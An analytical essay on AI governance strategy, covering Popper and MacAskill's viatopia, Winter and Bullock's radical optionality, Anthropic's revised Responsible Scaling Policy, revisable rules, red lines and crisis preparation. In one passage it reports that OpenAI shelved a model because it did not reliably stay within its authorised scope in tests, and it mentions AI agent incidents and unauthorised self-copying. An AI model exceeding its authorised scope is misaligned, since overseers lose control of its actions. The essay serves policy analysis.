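Karl Popper thought that public policy should concentrate on removing definite evils, such as hunger and war, instead of trying to build an ideal society. People who disagree about the best life can often agree that a famine is bad. Small reforms also let a government see and correct its mistakes, whereas leaders committed to a grand plan are tempted to silence anyone who reports that it is failing. The reductions in nuclear weapons support Popper's view, because American and Soviet leaders agreed to destroy missiles even though they wanted opposite kinds of society.

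The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that if reducing suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly would have a duty to do it. Popper can reply that he was advising governments on their priorities, not stating a complete theory of value. But he would then be conceding that something besides the absence of evils matters.

MacAskill makes a more practical objection in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a January 2026 Forethought essay. He expects superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every field, to bring many huge problems at once. Someone who always tackles the most urgent problem has no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security. Popper's method also relies on learning from mistakes, which helps little when a mistake can't be undone.

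MacAskill also rejects utopian plans, because most past utopias look terrible to later generations. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a stage at which society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. He compares this to the position of a teenager who has not chosen a career but knows a good education will be useful. A viatopia might have plenty of wealth, little risk of catastrophe, public debate in which better arguments tend to win, and ways to avoid war. One version, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted, is the *long reflection*, a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and work out what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill now thinks superintelligence might make this period quite short.

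A footnote defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If such an outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of either has an expected value of 50 and counts as a viatopia, while a society certain to reach 49 does not. Few people would call a society with a 50% chance of extinction a safe waystation. MacAskill's list of desirable conditions includes very low catastrophic risk, but this definition does not require it. For moral views that cannot measure value in this way, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an extremely bad one, which seems a better standard for everyone.

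His conditions can also conflict. Viatopian institutions must be hard to overturn, but people must remain free to discover that the institutions are wrong. One commenter on the essay doubted that "we" could ever agree on where to go, and called the hope of consensus a form of utopianism. Another suggested that society should stay provisional forever, since a viatopia might otherwise settle on a future that only seemed excellent.

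Naming a future to avoid is enough to guide policy when people can see which measure would help and that measure creates no comparable danger. But some measures protect against one danger while increasing another, as when an international authority reduces the risk of losing control of AI but increases the risk of tyranny. To choose between such measures, governments also need some view of what they want to preserve, such as citizens' power to replace their rulers. They do not need to estimate the value of the best possible future, which nobody knows how to do.

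### Tests for a useful term

Anyone proposing a name for a future can check it in four ways:

- **Mechanism.** The term should come with an account of how one event leads to the next.
- **Observable sign.** People who disagree about the future should be able to agree on whether the sign has appeared.
- **Contrast case.** There should be a similar situation to which the term does not apply. Otherwise everything seems to confirm it.
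- **Openness to revision.** Its users should say what evidence would make them change or drop it.

| Term | Mechanism | Observable sign | Contrast case | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight | Soot from large fires rises into the stratosphere and stays there | A nuclear war that burns few cities | Fires produce less soot, or rain removes it quickly |
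| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Voters' wishes affect policy less as AI does more work | A highly automated country whose citizens still overturn major decisions | Many such countries stay that way for decades |
| Viatopia | Safety, wealth and good debate make excellent futures likelier | None agreed | A rich, peaceful society that can no longer question its values | Unclear, because nobody can observe the expected value of the future |

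"Nuclear winter" is a useful name because scientists could test parts of the prediction behind it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes. Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere.

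Officials who use such a term in law can prepare for revisions to it by attaching the duty to a measurement, such as the share of benefit claims that AI decides without human review. A duty to publish that share would remain workable, and probably useful, even if researchers later abandoned the term. Courts enforcing a duty to "prevent gradual disempowerment" would instead have to settle a dispute between researchers.

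## Policies that keep options open, and how they have fared

Many proposals for AI now aim to make later action possible without settling in advance what that action should be. For example, a duty to publish how many benefit claims AI decides gives the next government information to act on without committing a government to a particular view of the future. These proposals use four kinds of policy.

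| Policy | What triggers it | Who acts | Option it preserves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity (reporting, testing, whistleblower protection) | Nothing; it starts at once | Governments, with information from developers | Regulating competently later | Officials see a danger and do nothing, or the experts leave |
| Conditional commitment | A specified capability or event | Developers, or regulators if it is law | Continuing development until there is evidence of danger | Nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, or the company withdraws its promise |
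| Revisable rule (sunset, review clause, delegated power) | A date, a review or an agency's decision | Legislatures and agencies | Correcting a mistaken rule | Legislators respond to pressure instead of evidence |
| Prohibition agreed in advance | An attempt to do the forbidden thing | States, ideally by treaty | Whatever the forbidden act would put out of reach | The wording is vague, or nobody can check compliance |

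### Radical optionality

The fullest case for building state capacity comes from two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid over-regulating AI in the short term while they acquire the staff, information and legal powers to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
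2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

In a preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published argument does not depend on this assumption, because people who expect a disaster have as much reason as optimists to want officials who understand the technology.

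The fourth assumption can be partly tested. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the institute published its first test results in May 2024. A government with money and a sense of urgency can evidently acquire some expertise within a year. Legal powers take longer to acquire, and the institute has had to rely on developers agreeing to give it access.

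The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the other 5 per cent would justify the cost "a thousand times over". For that to be true, a successful $1 billion programme would have to produce a benefit of $20 trillion, roughly a sixth of the world's annual output. Averting a catastrophe might be worth that much, but few programmes would have a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The same reasoning would also justify funding thousands of programmes at once, many of which would need the same few experts. Winter and Bullock are not persuaded when advocates of precaution multiply a small probability by an enormous loss to justify restricting AI.

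Winter and Bullock present radical optionality as an alternative to anticipatory governance, which they think depends on regulators predicting the course of technology. Guston distinguished anticipating from predicting to avoid this reading. By his definition, radical optionality is a form of anticipatory governance, though one in which the public has little part. Winter and Bullock's real opponents are people who want strict rules now.

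### What capacity costs the industry

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced systems to tell the bureau the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

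Preparing such a report costs more than emailing it. If each quarterly report takes ten specialists a month to prepare, and each specialist costs $1 million a year, the annual bill is about $3.3 million. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but a third of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million. The claim therefore holds for large developers, which do much of this work anyway, provided that the law exempts small ones.

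Other measures cost more. Winter and Bullock concede that audits, in which outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it, are "not quite as light-touch". Government testing is cheap unless the release has to wait for it. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a three-week wait would cost the company about $350 million, even if the testers charge nothing. The wait may still be well worth it.

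Whistleblower protection is much less burdensome, because it mostly requires companies not to punish people. Current American rules have a gap. California protects employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but few laws apply to advanced AI, so a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who came across a danger while working on something else might have no protection. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who told the authorities about a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

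Governments have so far spent little on these policies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, reports that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years and that the EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act. The largest cloud companies expected to invest more than $500 billion in 2026 alone. Governments need not match that figure, because inspecting a technology costs less than building it, but they have to compete with the companies for the same staff.

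Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July. One reader replied that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices technology companies, and that it is hard to build an expert staff when the president can fire any commissioner at will.

Another reader remarked that the harder problem is deciding when to use the capacity. Critics fear that officials with new powers will use them too readily. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will need a regulation that would prevent a loss of 50 units, and that a well-prepared government would impose it in 60 per cent of such cases. The capacity is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 50 = 3. But the same officials might also impose the regulation when AI does not need it, causing a loss of 10. If they make that mistake in more than a third of such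 cases, the expected loss exceeds 3 and the country would be better off unprepared. Winter and Bullock propose oversight by elected politicians, which helps only if the politicians judge the danger better than the officials do.

### Promises tied to a threshold

A *conditional commitment* is a promise or rule that a specified measure will follow if a specified capability or event appears. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily the same promise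 to pause.

Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold or only come close to it.
- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done less about safety than Anthropic had hoped.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND, for example, considers its highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

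The trouble with thresholds is clearest in biology. Anthropic's models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high either. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, and that 95 per cent of dangerous models and 70 per cent of harmless ones pass the quick tests. A pass then raises the probability of danger only from 20 to about 25 per cent. Longer laboratory trials give better evidence, but by the time they finish, developers have more powerful models.

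Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe this of itself, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

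The policy worked while compliance was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and it describes the burden as reasonable. The promise to pause was never tested. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, having to stop while others continued, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the promise because keeping it might become too burdensome, which is when outsiders would most need to rely on it.

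Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy led the company to build safeguards that it still uses, and similar frameworks became legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, reports that some outsiders now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, which goes too far given those results. But a company can withdraw a promise it wrote itself, and nobody outside Anthropic had the power to stop it from doing so.

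The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to meet the industry-wide standards if it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them. This has the same weakness as the earlier example of two governments that each hold back if they expect the other to, because each side needs a way to check on the other. Anthropic also sets public goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

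Some of the new thresholds are also hard to check. One applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Checking this would require estimating how fast research would have gone without the model.

Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Not every change has loosened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

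### Pausing after something goes wrong

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 provide more evidence about restraint that costs money. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. After a security incident in July involving its AI agents, it also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, records that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

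On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began to release the model. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Crossing the threshold changed how OpenAI released the model but did not delay the release for long.

Later that month, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, it also shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a release is expensive when rivals are bringing out new models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, six months after dropping its promise to do so.

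Companies have stopped work after an incident even though one of them would no longer promise in advance to stop. An incident settles some of the doubts that tests leave open. It also gives a company selfish reasons to pause, such as avoiding lawsuits and new laws. But a pause that follows an incident comes too late if the first failure does irreversible damage. The company also decides when the pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and outsiders have no agreed way to test that confidence.

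The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might provide one. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could withdraw as freely as Anthropic withdrew its pledge. It is too recent to show whether the signatories will keep to it when doing so is against their interests.

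### Rules made to be revised

Legislators have three ways to make a rule easier to correct. A *sunset* ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. A *review clause* requires them or an agency to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force meanwhile. A *delegated power* lets an agency change the details without a new law.

A sunset clause does not guarantee that legislators will reconsider a law before renewing it. In 2001 the US Congress set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed some of them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. Delegating the power to adjust rules has a better precedent in the Montreal Protocol. Its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a gas the treaty already covers, and the decision binds them all without each country having to ratify it.

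Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for delegation with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have updated it much faster. Comparing the $6 million with the threshold exaggerates the gap, since the cost of a final run excludes earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

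The fixed threshold assured small companies that the law would never apply to them. An agency that can lower the threshold to cover a dangerous model could also lower it enough to cover start-ups. That flexibility leaves everyone outside the government less certain about whom the law will cover, and some companies might prefer a fixed threshold even if it is a worse rule.

Regulators can amend the annexes and procedures of the EU's AI Act, but its basic definitions are fixed. For example, the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so a company that modifies an existing model may not know whether the Act treats it as the maker of a new one.

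The law that postponed the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay can be seen as a sensible correction to an unrealistic timetable, but the EU had set that timetable itself, and industry had lobbied for relief. Whether the main cause was poor preparation or political pressure, the EU postponed the duties when companies were first about to face the cost of complying. Further delay after the standards are ready would point to political pressure.

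The amending law also tightened one part of the Act, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. Lawmakers found it easier to ban specific abuses than to enforce broad duties on thousands of ordinary businesses.

In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage complains that industry lobbying greatly weakened both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a safety policy but does not require the policy to be good. The RAISE Act will require a detailed policy, but Brundage points out that it could be "detailed garbage". The act also doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its own policy. Brundage has an interest in closing this gap, because he founded an organisation that promotes outside audits. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January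 2027, and nobody yet knows how companies will respond when compliance conflicts with a release date.

### Red lines

At the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for international *red lines*, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no state would allow. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Six months after the call, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that binding international coordination was close to impossible under present conditions.

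A prohibition gives up one option to preserve others. If states forbid AI systems that copy themselves without permission, for example, they lose a few possible uses but keep the ability to shut a system down. Agreeing early is attractive, as it was with blinding lasers, because few people yet have money or military plans at stake.

Red lines are easier to draw around a use of AI than around an ability. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government knows what this forbids. A ban on models that could help make a biological weapon is harder to obey, because a developer may learn that a model has the ability only after training it. Such a ban has to specify what the developer must do next, such as deleting the model or keeping it under guard, and who will confirm that the developer has done so.

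Verification is the main obstacle in either case. Outsiders cannot inspect how a country's nuclear command uses AI. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training, and that the United States has little reason to restrain an industry in which it leads. A red line that nobody can check may still help, because a government that crosses it has to hide what it is doing from its own officials as well as foreigners.

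### The case against early rules

The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for *permissionless innovation*, under which people may try new technologies without asking first, and governments deal with harms through existing laws and voluntary standards. The argument is strong because the harms of restriction are hard to see. Nobody can name the patients who died because a company never developed a drug, for example. Officials who fear blame for more visible harms, such as those from a new drug, will therefore restrict too much. Winter and Bullock, who reject a purely hands-off policy, still think over-regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. They also contrast America's hands-off treatment of the early internet with a 1992 law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly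 obsolete.

Critics of permissionless innovation reply that the same reasoning would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Opponents of all new rules must therefore assume that AI will not become nearly so dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Permissionless innovation also relies on liability, which is weakest for the largest disasters. The case for it is strongest where mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse, as they are in most current uses of AI.

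A second objection is *regulatory lock-in*, in which an early rule or agency outlasts the conditions that justified it. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions will be hard to change once they are set up, and that their design will constrain later policy. In a sudden crisis, governments also tend to use the institutions they already have, including badly designed ones.

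But governments can also lock in the absence of rules. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with a federal one. Europe's experience also suggests that rules are easier to change when companies want them loosened. There is less evidence that legislators can tighten a weak rule as quickly, so people who fear under-regulation also have reason to worry about lock-in.

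Critics also warn of *capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers know far more about AI than officials do, and many of the best candidates for government jobs come from those developers or hope to join them. Rules with fixed costs also protect established companies, as the $3.3 million report in the earlier example would if start-ups had to produce it. Winter and Bullock find it promising that some leading developers have asked for mandatory audits, though a sceptic would ask whether those developers simply want a cost that smaller rivals cannot afford.

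The remedy for regulatory capture depends on how it happens. If officials depend on companies for information, government testers and protected whistleblowers make capture less likely. Exempting small firms spares them the fixed costs of compliance. None of these measures stops lobbying. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry spent about $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. But companies also lobby for weak laws or none, so refusing to regulate does not free a government from their influence.

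The last major objection is *displacement*. If democracies restrict AI, research may move to countries with looser rules, where less careful developers may build the same technology. For this reason, Winter and Bullock doubt that such restrictions would reduce the overall risk of catastrophe. Anthropic made the same argument about companies when it dropped its promise to pause.

This objection is stronger against some measures than others. No developer would leave the United States to avoid filing a quarterly report. A law can also cover every company that sells in a market, wherever it is based, as the EU's AI Act does. A company then can't escape the law by moving its laboratory unless it also stops selling there. Displacement is a much stronger objection to a moratorium in one country, especially for AI with military uses, where the state is the customer. Supporters of a moratorium therefore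 need either an international agreement or evidence that the leading countries are far enough ahead to pause without losing their lead.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may not reach such an agreement until a disaster makes the harm from inaction obvious. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. A crisis draws attention to a problem and weakens the people who usually veto reform, but only for a short time. Countries that have prepared can shape the new rules that others will have to accept.

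A terrible event is not enough by itself. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that it produced little durable machinery for handling similar threats. Countries disputed its origin, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The researchers conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules under four conditions:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
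- It harms all the major powers about equally.
- People already trust the technical experts in the field.
- Institutions for coordination already exist.

These conditions come from three main cases, in finance, cybersecurity and public health, which is a small basis for a general rule. If the conditions are correct, many AI disasters would be unlikely to lead countries to cooperate. An attack with AI-designed weapons would probably hit one country harder than others, and the victim might suspect a rival. A failure that froze banks everywhere at once would be more likely to lead to cooperation, because finance already has international regulators.

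Governments can improve the odds by preparing during calmer times. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend several steps:

- **Draft treaties in advance.** American officials had a full text on refrigerant gases ready years before countries agreed to limit them in 2016.
- **Define emergency powers and their triggers.** A government could, for example, demand data or restrict a system for a limited time, subject to the courts.
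- **Give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies,** and form teams of experts from allied countries.
- **Set up hotlines** between governments, like the one between Washington and Moscow.
- **Build ways to shut systems down,** and rehearse decisions in exercises.

Recent events fit part of this argument. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments agreed on this without inspecting each other's models, though a hotline is far from a treaty and the timing does not prove that the incidents led to it.

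Emergency powers are the most dangerous item on the list. Winter and Bullock leave them out of their proposals because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. As an example, they say the US Department of War abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency the government might need to do some of the same things, such as forcing a company to change a model. Short time limits and quick access to a judge would reduce the danger, but a government that already controlled its courts could ignore both.

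Preparing for a crisis also does nothing about harms that never cause one. If people lose influence to AI little by little, as in gradual disempowerment, no single event will prompt ministers to negotiate, and the draft treaty will go unused. A government worried about that outcome would have to track something that changes slowly, such as the cost of taking back work from AI, and agree beforehand on the level at which it must act.
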